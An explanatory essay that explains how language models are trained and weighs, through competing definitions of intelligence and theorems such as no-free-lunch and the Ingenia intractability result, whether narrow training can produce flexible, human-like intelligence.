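# Can flexible, human-like intelligence come from training on narrow tasks?

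## The question, and how today's AI systems are trained

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn most of their abilities by repetition. Developers give a system a task that a computer can grade, such as predicting the next word of a text or solving an equation, and repeat it a very large number of times, adjusting the system slightly after each round. Some researchers think that enough of this training produces intelligence as flexible as a person's, while others think it produces many separate skills that may look like flexible intelligence from the outside.

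A chess program may play better than anyone alive, but it can do nothing else unless engineers rebuild it. A person who plays chess can also learn to cook or train for a new job. This ability to learn is also why people take skill at chess as a sign of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) pointed out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some wider ability to learn it. The same inference fails for a program, because its skill may come entirely from the engineers who wrote it.

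Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit neither picture. The same model can discuss a chess opening, suggest a dinner and draft a job application. Yet its training is narrow, meaning that it consists of repeated practice on one task, or on a fixed set of tasks, each with its own measure of success. It is disputed whether the resulting abilities are narrow too.

### How developers make a language model

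A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training the model means changing these weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of them.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. Given "She poured the tea into the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary: a high one to "cup", a lower one to "pot", almost none to "Tuesday". The penalty, or loss, depends only on the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next:

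loss = −log *p*

If the next token is "cup" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. With a probability of 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6. An algorithm works out which way each weight should move to make the loss a little smaller, moves them all slightly, and goes on to the next stretch of text. Nobody teaches the model grammar or geography as a subject. It learns them only as far as they help it predict the next token.

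The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is one of the few developers that describe the whole process in public. Its report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), covers six models. The team trained the largest, which has about 375 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Someone reading 250 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 115,000 years to read that much. The team then continued the same training on another 1.9 trillion tokens, which were chosen more carefully and came in much longer passages.

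After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which attempts that score well become more likely. Barber and Denain, in an article for the research group Epoch AI, explain that it requires a task, a set of actions the model can take, and a grader that scores the attempt. If the task is to fix a bug in a program, the grader runs the program's tests. Other tasks may be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of a holiday-rental site, or to turn raw sales figures into a table of revenue by region. Developers began with mathematics and code, where a machine can easily check the answer, and have since added a lot of office work.

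*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report by the chipmaker NVIDIA on its own model, describes training in which the model attempts each task 16 times. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. In the simplest version of the usual method, each success is then 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failures less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. People who build such tasks therefore look for ones that the model solves only some of the time.

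NVIDIA ran this on a wide mix of tasks at once: command-line work, spreadsheets and other office work, software engineering, web search, mathematics, science, safety and ordinary chat. Some of these tasks have no answer that a machine can mark right or wrong, so the grader may be another language model with a list of criteria.

Developers add other steps, such as having the model imitate worked examples or rewarding answers that people prefer, but the order of the two main stages is standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes this order as the general practice. *Kimi K3* (2026), which covers a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, lists reinforcement learning among the main features of the model's later training.

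The same recipe can make a chess specialist. For *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers assembled 54 billion tokens of online games between people for pretraining, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The model scored 1 if every move of its solution matched the correct line, and 0 otherwise. The K2 Team and NVIDIA used exercises of the same form but with different material, so the narrowness of an exercise does not by itself determine the range of what a model can learn from it.

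### Why some call the result narrow and others general

A language model can be considered narrow because each of its training exercises has one measure of success, and none of those measures is based on adaptability. The same model can be considered general because of the range of its uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes the second view and defines general-purpose AI by the variety of tasks it can perform. It applies this definition broadly, including systems that predict the structure of many kinds of biological molecule, on the ground that people can adapt them to other tasks.

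It would be better to rate systems on a scale of generality than to call them either "narrow" or "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who objected to that split and proposed five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. A system at the top level can do the entire range of human cognitive work. Much of the disagreement over "narrow" and "general" goes away once people say whether they mean the training or the trained system. The rest is about how the training leads to the system's abilities.

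### Three claims about what narrow training can do

The claim that "narrow training can produce general ability" could mean three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The claim may mean that training on a single narrow task is enough if the task is repeated enough times. People have in mind pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Being able to multiply helps a model predict what follows "17 × 24 =", and having followed the plot helps it predict the name that the detective announces in the last chapter. But it is unclear whether pretraining counts as one task. It has one scoring rule, but the text contains translations, proofs, recipes and court rulings, so one could just as well say that the model practises thousands of tasks under a single rule. Predicting chess moves is also a single task, and nobody expects it to teach a model about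 cooking, so anyone who makes this claim also has to say which single tasks are rich enough.

A more modest claim is that training on many narrow tasks together produces general ability. The idea is that a model with a limited number of weights and ten thousand different things to do will do better with methods that serve many of them than with a separate trick for each. But the model may still learn the separate tricks. Researchers have to test it on tasks outside its training set to find out which it has learned.

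The remaining claim is that developers can build flexible intelligence by training specialists and then joining them. For its largest model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five separate experts, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions (which included learning when not to answer), and then combined their weights into one model. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist "teachers" and had a single "student" model learn from them: the student writes an answer and the teacher for that subject scores it token by token. NVIDIA did this because putting more kinds of task in one training run leaves fewer examples of each in any batch, which weakens the training signal from each. Developers can also join parts without changing the weights, as when a product such as ChatGPT combines several models with web access and other software. The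 doubt is whether a system joined in these ways can recognize connections between specialties, as someone in a hospital of organ specialists must do to see that a rash and a cough are symptoms of one disease.

Large models now often go through all of these stages, so we can't tell from a finished model's success which part of the training was responsible. The stages also overlap. NVIDIA put question-and-answer exercises into its pretraining text, partly to help skills carry over between tasks, and the K2 Team added records of AI agents at work well before reinforcement learning began. Only experiments that change one part of the training and hold the others fixed can separate the three claims.

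### What "flexible" can mean

The term "flexible, human-like intelligence" is just as vague. Flexibility can mean already having many skills, like a handyman who can plaster, wire and plumb. It can also mean learning fast, like a guest who has never seen a card game before and is winning by the third hand. Or it can mean combining ideas from distant fields, as Charles Darwin did when he read Thomas Malthus on human population growth and found in it a mechanism for the origin of species.

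It is easy to confuse how many things a machine can do with how quickly it learns. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with something like human range. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions of AGI partly by whether they concern what a system can already do or what it can learn to do. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) draws a similar distinction between "flexible" systems, which people can configure for many tasks, and "adaptive" ones, which reconfigure themselves to suit the problem without human intervention.

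A system could learn quickly without having many skills, or the reverse. A bright six-year-old learns quickly but can do rather little, while a model could need trillions of tokens to learn a vast range of skills. Sample efficiency is the amount of skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience, and Chollet even defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Connecting ideas is also a separate ability, since plenty of people know some biology and some economics but have never connected the two.

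### Transfer, fluid intelligence and in-context learning

Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. It is called near transfer when the tasks are closely related, as when someone who can drive a car quickly learns to drive a van. It is called far transfer when the tasks are only loosely related. Parents who hope that chess lessons will improve their child's arithmetic are hoping for far transfer. Transfer can also be negative, meaning that training on one task makes performance at another worse. For example, a driver in a country where the gear lever is on the other side may reach for it with the wrong hand.

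There is no sharp line between near and far transfer, and drawing one is even harder for language models. We know roughly what a schoolchild has practised, but when the training data runs to 15 trillion tokens, a task that seems unlike anything in it may closely resemble many of its examples.

Psychologists, following Raymond Cattell, distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill. Working out how to get a sofa up an unfamiliar staircase takes fluid intelligence, while knowing the French word for "sofa" is part of crystallized intelligence. Tests of fluid intelligence depend on the test-taker not having practised the puzzles, which is a fair assumption about most people. If a model was trained on thousands of similar puzzles, the same test may measure crystallized skill instead.

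In-context learning is learning a new task from what is in the model's input, without any change to its weights. For example, a user might paste in three of a shop's old product descriptions and ask for a fourth in the same style, or explain the house rules of a family card game and then start to play. If that text is removed from the input, the model loses the skill. In-context learning matters to the argument because slow training can produce a model that learns quickly. A model trained on trillions of tokens may need only three examples to learn something new.

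### The main positions, and what evidence can test

Proponents of scale think that predicting text, with enough data and computing power, is sufficient for general ability. Others emphasise varied training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Barber and Denain, wrote that models trained on many checkable tasks develop, on their own, strategies that people would recognise as reasoning. The idea that general intelligence can be assembled from specialised parts appeals naturally to anyone who thinks, as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did, that the human mind is itself a collection of special-purpose programs. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* argues that scale cannot bridge the gap to general intelligence and that the missing piece is a system's ability to reconfigure itself.

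Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, object to using human intelligence as the standard. They argue that people are specialists too, and that even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen plays chess poorly compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Some writers think machines have already reached human-level intelligence.

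The answer depends partly on how flexible intelligence is defined, and changing the definition can reverse the verdict on the same system. A theorem can show that narrow learning must, or cannot, lead to a certain result, but only under assumptions that real training may not meet. Experiments can test whether practice at one task raises general ability in people, the only minds that everyone agrees are flexible.

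Researchers can control everything that goes into training a small model, so they can watch for when many tasks produce one shared method. Experiments on large models can show whether training in one field helps in another, though nobody can be quite sure what the pretraining text already contained. Tests on unfamiliar puzzles come closest to measuring how fast a system learns, as long as the puzzles stay unfamiliar.

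Statistical studies test whether models that score well on one task tend to score well on others, as people do. They can find a common factor without explaining what causes it. The record of leading systems in mathematics, research and forecasting shows what the whole training process can now achieve, including whether it can produce systems that connect distant ideas, but not which stage of training is responsible.

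## Definitions of intelligence and the answers they imply

A hypothetical machine can do every job in a small town, from filling teeth to clearing drains, because it has practised each one for the equivalent of ten thousand years. When a bakery opens, the machine needs another ten thousand years of practice to bake a decent loaf. Some people would call it the most intelligent thing in town because it can do so many jobs, while others would disagree because it learns new ones more slowly than anyone else there. They could agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about its intelligence, because they mean different things by the word.

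Part of the dispute about narrow training is over how to define intelligence. Some definitions are based only on what a system can do, while others also take into account how much practice it needed or how much help it had from engineers.

### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply equally to a person, a dog and a computer program. They boiled down the many definitions already in use to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a board game or a stock market. They then turned the phrase into a formula:

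Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

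The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, since each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Intelligence tests also reward this preference. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58.

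A specialist does badly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, earns high rewards in one environment and almost none in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. This learner plays terrible chess, but it earns some reward in a huge number of simple environments.

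Under Legg and Hutter's definition, how an agent acquired its skill makes no difference. They "simply do not care" about the objection that a machine could pass any test by looking up its answers in an impossibly large table, because a machine that succeeds in so many environments is extremely useful whatever is inside it. They also don't penalize agents for using a lot of computing power. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller.

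Learning during the test does count under this definition. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it will miss rewards if it takes a long time to work out the rules. Practice before the test carries no penalty, so the town machine's ten thousand years of dentistry would not lower its score.

The formula gives very little credit for skill in complicated environments. Suppose the shortest program describing a dental surgery is 1,000 bits long, which is surely far too short. Perfect dentistry would then add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises this as an objection: almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the ones below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. This makes the formula hard to apply to language models, because most of what makes them useful, such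 as drafting a contract or finding a bug in a large program, happens in complicated environments.

Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no algorithm can compute K for every environment. The length of the shortest program also depends on the computer it is written for, so switching computers can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for very capable agents, but admitted that they had no elegant solution. They also suspected that people might not score very high, since so much of the brain is specialized for processing human senses.

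On this definition, narrow training could in principle produce general intelligence, even if the result were ten thousand separate tricks, provided the tricks covered enough environments. But the environments include every one that a computer could simulate, and no developer can train a system on all of them in advance.

### Efficiency at acquiring skill

Chollet objects to measuring everything on one absolute scale. He thinks that a measure of intelligence only makes sense for a chosen range of tasks, and he chooses the tasks that matter to people. He also counts what the skill cost. For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is:

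intelligence = generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version also multiplies by the level of skill and by how much people value the task, allows for different courses of training, and averages over all the tasks in the range.

Chollet defines the three terms in relation to the shortest program that does the task well enough, here called the solution. Priors are the share of the solution, from 0 to 1, that the system contains before training. Experience is the amount of relevant information new to the system that it receives during training, as a proportion of the solution's length. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing given the system's starting state and the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. It also runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0 if the training problems already reveal the whole solution.

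Chollet gives a small example in which the shortest program that fits the training examples fails on a new one. A system has to label numbers as true or false, and its training examples are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The shortest rule discarded information that turned out to be useful, and a system that generalizes well has to keep some of that information.

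In an example with invented numbers, two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. System A needs 0.8 of experience, so its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. System B needs 9.8, so its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 9.8) = 0.05. By this definition, A is ten times as intelligent as B, even though they perform the task equally well.

Experience can be greater than 1 because Chollet counts information every time a learner receives it, and a slow learner may need the same information many times. If one student masters a topic in ten lessons and another needs a hundred, he counts ten lessons for the first and a hundred for the second. He would therefore give the town machine a very low score, however good its fillings were.

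He goes further and says that using unlimited data to reach superhuman skill at a task brings us no closer to general AI. He gives the example of a very simple system, a table that stores past situations, each with a good response. In a new situation, the system copies the response from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game. But it would be no better at handling a situation unlike all the stored ones, because extra data fills gaps in the table without changing how the system generalizes.

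Chollet thought that the neural networks of 2019 were much like this table. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beaten top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. The program had also learned a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

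### When the thing learned is a way of learning

The argument about the table works because the table's method never changes. Even with more data, the system still looks for the nearest match. Training a neural network may change how it responds to new material, as well as what it knows. If training makes the model capable of in-context learning, for example, then the training data has given it a way of learning.

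Suppose that system B's long training had this effect. It now meets an unrelated task, also with a difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.2, and needs only 0.3 of experience to master it. Its score on this task is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1, which is twenty times its old score and twice A's. (These numbers are invented too.)

Whether B deserves the new score depends on when one starts counting its experience. If one starts with a network of random weights, all of B's past training is experience, and B looks like a slow learner that has finally made progress. If one starts with the finished model, the past training is part of B's starting state and counts as priors only to the extent that it contains the solution to the new task. Chollet's basic version does not cover this kind of progress, because the system returns to a blank state before each task, though he says it could be extended to a system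 that keeps learning.

His own text partly supports starting with the finished model. He writes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself is to acquire skills across a broad range. He also says that inborn strategies for learning should not count against a system, because they are its intelligence. People get such strategies from evolution, and nobody counts that evolutionary history as part of the time a child has spent practising the piano.

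Pretraining supplies far more information than evolution does, which weakens the comparison between them. Chollet notes that evolution can pass on only a small amount of information through DNA, and a baby is not born knowing any chemistry, whereas pretraining draws on whole libraries of text. When a model seems to learn a new task from three examples, it may already contain most of the solution. In that case its priors are high, the generalization difficulty is low, and it deserves little credit for learning quickly. It is also hard to separate knowing how to learn from knowing a lot, since knowledge makes learning easier, and Chollet admits that the boundary is subjective.

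Chollet is right that high skill after unlimited practice does not show that a system can do anything else. But this does not mean that such practice can never produce a general learner, and Chollet allowed that methods based on neural networks might generalize more strongly. To find out, researchers have to give a trained model tasks whose solutions it does not already contain. Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC, now known as ARC-AGI, for this purpose.

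### Whether people are specialists too

Legg and Hutter suspected that human intelligence is specialized, and Chollet says so outright. *AI Must Embrace Specialization*, published in February 2026, makes this claim its main argument for changing the goal of AI research. The paper is by Judah Goldfeder of Columbia University, Philippe Wyder of the company Distyl, and Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv of New York University.

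According to the paper, people who call human intelligence general usually mean either that an educated adult can do a wide range of things or that people can train for any job. The paper argues that both ideas are circular because they measure the range by what humans do. People don't notice the tasks they can't do, such as finding their way by echolocation, as bats can. Even the abilities they admire may be poor evidence of generality. Chess was easier for computers to master than walking, which seems effortless to us. The paper attributes this to evolution, which prepared people for walking but left them bad at chess.

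Chollet's examples are more telling because they compare nearly identical tasks. When people look for the shortest route through a small number of dots on a page, they do almost as well as possible. When they look for the longest route, they do worse than a computer following one of the simplest rules, which is to always go to the farthest unvisited dot. People are also good at fitting shapes together on a flat surface, worse in three dimensions and helpless in four. These differences suggest that human intelligence is specialized for getting around on the ground.

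Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to outdo people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns. They expect specialists to do best, since a system with limited resources has to spread them more thinly if it takes on unrelated tasks, such as folding proteins and folding laundry.

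In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that human generality is "simply an illusion", and that people are bad at chess because they don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but argued that the brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, because brains and the large models behind today's AI are approximate Turing machines, meaning that they come close to an idealized computer that can run any program. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

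According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), LeCun accepts that people are general over the problems they can imagine, but says there are many they can't. His critics answer that someone can be a generalist without being the best at every task, especially compared with a machine like a calculator. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, even if their brains are Turing machines in theory.

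The appeal to Turing machines isn't enough to show general intelligence. An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, but it doesn't learn to play chess until someone supplies the right program. With unlimited time and data, the town machine is general too, because it would eventually get to the bakery.

The invention of chess is better evidence. Evolution never selected humans for playing board games or designing airliners, so human abilities extend far beyond the problems that shaped them. People hope narrow training will do something similar for machines. Chollet makes a similar point about the human body, which evolved for running on the savannah and can also climb Everest, but is useless on Venus. He concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Hassabis's concession about finite systems makes his view fairly close to Chollet's.

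The paper's example of Magnus Carlsen, whom it calls bad at chess by a computer's standards, also fits poorly with its own measure. The example shows how good a person can get, but the proposed goal is about how fast a system learns, and most people can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon. The example does show that a fast learner may be limited in how good it can get.

"Speed" also needs a definition. A program that plays a million simulated games against itself overnight learns quickly if we measure elapsed time, but slowly if we count games. Chollet would count the games. Goldfeder and colleagues welcome practice in simulation as a way to overtake people, so they could accept elapsed time as the measure. If the town machine could complete its ten thousand years of baking in a simulator overnight, it might do very well by their standard and terribly by Chollet's.

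### Who does the adapting

It also matters who arranged for the machine to practise baking. If engineers had to build the simulator, choose the settings and restart the training, one could say that the engineers did the adapting. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independent monograph that Boris Kriuk published in May 2026, builds a definition on this idea. The definition concerns hyperparameters. These are settings such as a learning system's size or how far each training step moves its weights, which people choose because the system doesn't work them out from data.

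A system is adaptive, in this sense, to the extent that, over some range of tasks, it performs about as well as hand-tuned specialist systems, needs no one to change its settings between tasks, and reconfigures itself according to what it infers about each task. The last condition excludes a huge fixed model that has learned every task in advance, though Legg and Hutter's definition would count such a model as intelligent.

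The monograph turns the idea into an index:

adaptivity = (1 − *h* ÷ *h*max) × *ρ*

Here *h* is the number of settings that people have to choose for each task, *h*max is the number for a specialist system tuned by hand, and *ρ* is the new system's performance as a share of the specialist's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the specialist needs 50 settings, while the new system needs 5 and performs 90% as well. The new system's index is (1 − 5 ÷ 50) × 0.9 = 0.81. Kriuk accepts that the index is crude and that developers could game it by moving their choices to an earlier stage. The index also leaves out how much data the system used.

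Language models are hard to place on this scale. Kriuk counts choosing a prompt template as setting a hyperparameter, and so concludes that these models have changed the human's role without eliminating it. But Kriuk also accepts in-context learning as a way for a system to reconfigure itself, and in-context learning usually starts with something a person typed. It would be sensible to distinguish between saying what the task is and finding out how to make the system do it. Nobody thinks a new employee lacks intelligence because the manager had to explain the job, but we might doubt the employee's intelligence if the manager had to try thirty wordings before one worked.

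Kriuk also objects that a large model can't change its own structure, so it remains the same kind of network even when a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) would suit the problem better. Human brains also keep the same basic structure from one problem to the next. The limitation seems less serious for a model that can use a computer, because it can write a decision tree as a program and run it.

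The monograph's subtitle calls adaptive intelligence "the missing stage" between narrow and general intelligence, which assumes a single path from one to the other. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects that assumption, building on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of it. On this view, an AI system may be superhuman in one field and worse than people in another, and even within a single field it may combine deep insight with errors that few people would make. Such a system has no definite place on a line from narrow to general. It could also be highly adaptive for some tasks while needing constant help with others. Kriuk's index at least allows for this, because it depends on the range of tasks chosen.

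If developers trained a system only on narrow tasks, they would have to show different things to satisfy each definition:

| Definition | What would count as success for narrow training | How earlier practice counts |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: success across all computable environments | One agent earns high rewards in a vast range of environments, above all the simple ones | It doesn't; a giant table of stored answers would be acceptable |
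| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skill | The system masters tasks that its training did not already solve, using little new information | Against the system, except where it has become a way of learning |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: speed of adaptation | The system quickly learns useful new tasks and becomes better at them than people; it may be a set of specialists | It doesn't, as long as each new task takes little time |
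| *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*: no tuning by people | The system reconfigures itself for each task and nearly matches specialists tuned by hand | Only if people must choose new settings for each task |

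## Arguments and theorems about what narrow learning can produce

Several writers have tried, without running experiments, to work out what narrow training can produce. Some offer mathematical proofs, while others argue from how people form beliefs or how an economy divides work. These arguments all depend on assumptions about the tasks, the data or the learner, and most of the disagreement is over whether real training satisfies those assumptions.

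### No free lunch

A club admits people by a secret rule based on three facts: whether they own a bicycle, whether they speak French and whether they were born in winter. That makes eight kinds of applicant. An outsider has seen the club's decisions on seven of them and wants to predict the eighth.

There are 2^8 = 256 possible rules, and exactly two fit all seven decisions. They differ only in whether they admit the eighth kind of applicant. If every rule is equally likely, the seven decisions don't help predict the eighth, and any method of prediction will be right half the time, even one that finds the obvious pattern and predicts the opposite.

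*The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which says that every learner does equally well on cases it has not seen when performance is averaged over all possible problems, with equal weight on each. People sometimes take this to rule out a general learner, since whatever a system gains on some problems it must lose on others.

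But equal weighting is a strange assumption, because almost all possible rules have no pattern. If the club used 20 yes-or-no facts, there would be about a million kinds of applicant and 2^1,048,576 possible rules. Programs shorter than 1,000 bits can express fewer than 2^1000 of them. Nearly all the rest are enormous lists of arbitrary decisions. Real clubs, languages and the weather don't work that way. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence gives most of the weight to simple environments, and with that weighting some learners are much better than others.

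In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) adds that a good model exists for any particular function a computer can calculate. Whether learning from experience works at all then depends on what our universe is like, as David Hume argued in the 18th century, and mathematics alone can't settle it.

The theorem does show that every learner needs some assumption about which patterns to expect, known as an inductive bias. It also implies that practice on one task can't help with another unless the two have something in common. For example, if a second club picks its rule at random, knowing the first club's rule doesn't help a learner predict it.

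A system can also learn its bias. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Jonathan Baxter, 2000) considers a learner that is given many tasks drawn from the same source and looks for a limited set of candidate rules that contains a good one for each task. Baxter proved that if a set works on enough of the tasks, it will probably also contain good rules for new tasks from that source. For example, someone who has studied fifty clubs and found that birthdays matter in none of them can ignore birthdays when studying the fifty-first.

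This gives some support to the claim that many narrow tasks together can produce general ability. However, the guarantee only covers new tasks from the same source as the training tasks, so it doesn't show that a system trained on spreadsheets could learn to write novels.

### The Ingenia theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out learning human behaviour, because human behaviour is full of patterns. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues present a theorem intended to rule it out. They conclude that building a system with human-like thinking is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that anything developers make in the next few decades will be at best a decoy.

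They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, with no errors in them, and she can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. The authors also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person does exist. Her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is this:

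*Given:* a number K, and a way of sampling pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D.

*Task:* find a program no longer than K, for an algorithm A, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those a person might show in s. |B_s| ÷ |B| is therefore the chance that a behaviour picked at random is in B_s. The margins δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n².

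This is a very low bar. If there are eight possible behaviours and a person might show two of them, choosing at random succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 100 and margins of 1/n², the algorithm needs to succeed only 25.01% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia needs to find such an algorithm in only one of every 10,000 attempts.

A problem is intractable if every method for solving it takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of n. For example, a method that takes 2^n steps needs twice as long for each extra bit. At n = 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years.

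To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, is promised that one of two things is true, and must find out which. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts every label, or no program of that size predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

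The proof then goes by contradiction. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method the labelled samples, as if the inputs were situations and the labels were human behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

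When no short program can beat a coin toss, the method can't produce one, so the answer is "chance". When a perfect program exists, the method will sometimes find one that beats a coin toss, and running it many times makes it unlikely that every run fails. If one run in a hundred succeeds, for instance, the chance that a thousand runs all fail is less than 1 in 20,000. The procedure would still be fast, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast learning method can't exist.

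### What the proof assumes about the data

The trouble is in the step that feeds the samples to the learning method. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, so a method could work very well on human behaviour and fail on these samples. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for both distributions and so prove only that no method can learn every function that is easy to compute. Computer scientists have known that since the 1980s.

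He tests the proof by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one could replace "human-like AI" with "recognising the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled pictures. The same argument would then show that learning to recognise them is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would even show that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey is intractable.

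It is a mistake to conclude that a particular case is hard because the problem is hard in general. Scheduling is NP-hard in general, for example, but it doesn't follow that next week's rota for six people will take impractically long to work out. Likewise, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn.

Almost none of the possible strings of a thousand bits are things a person might say, so a random choice has practically no chance of being human-like. Even a program that answers "I don't know" to everything would easily clear the theorem's low bar, if that answer is natural in at least one situation out of a hundred and stays about that common as situations get longer. Nobody would call this program human-like, but if it clears the bar, a theorem that no fast method can clear it isn't about real human behaviour. A higher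 bar might make the problem hard, but that would need a different proof.

Defenders of the theorem could answer that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. If so, the data might contain the results of arbitrary algorithms, including cryptographic ones that nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy anticipated this answer, arguing that people have little working memory and so write down their intermediate steps, and that data including those steps may be much easier to learn from. Leaving the steps out could make the task impossible, but it would also make the task rather pointless, since no AI or other person could predict messages that someone has encrypted with a secret random key. To repair the proof this way, defenders would have to find behaviour that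 is both unlearnable and important to human thinking.

Guerzhoy also thinks that any repaired proof would have to deal with inductive bias. Networks designed for images, for example, assume that nearby parts of a picture are related, which makes natural photographs easier to learn. Some bias might similarly make human behaviour easier to learn. He presents this as an obstacle to a proof about real human data, not as an error in the existing proof, which allows for any learning method. He accepts that nobody may ever find a suitable bias.

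Children are also a problem for the theorem. Starting with whatever biases evolution gave them, they learn to behave like the people around them, and they don't need trillions of years to do it. The argument makes any method freely available to Dr. Ingenia and assumes that thinking is computation, so she could in principle use the method a child uses.

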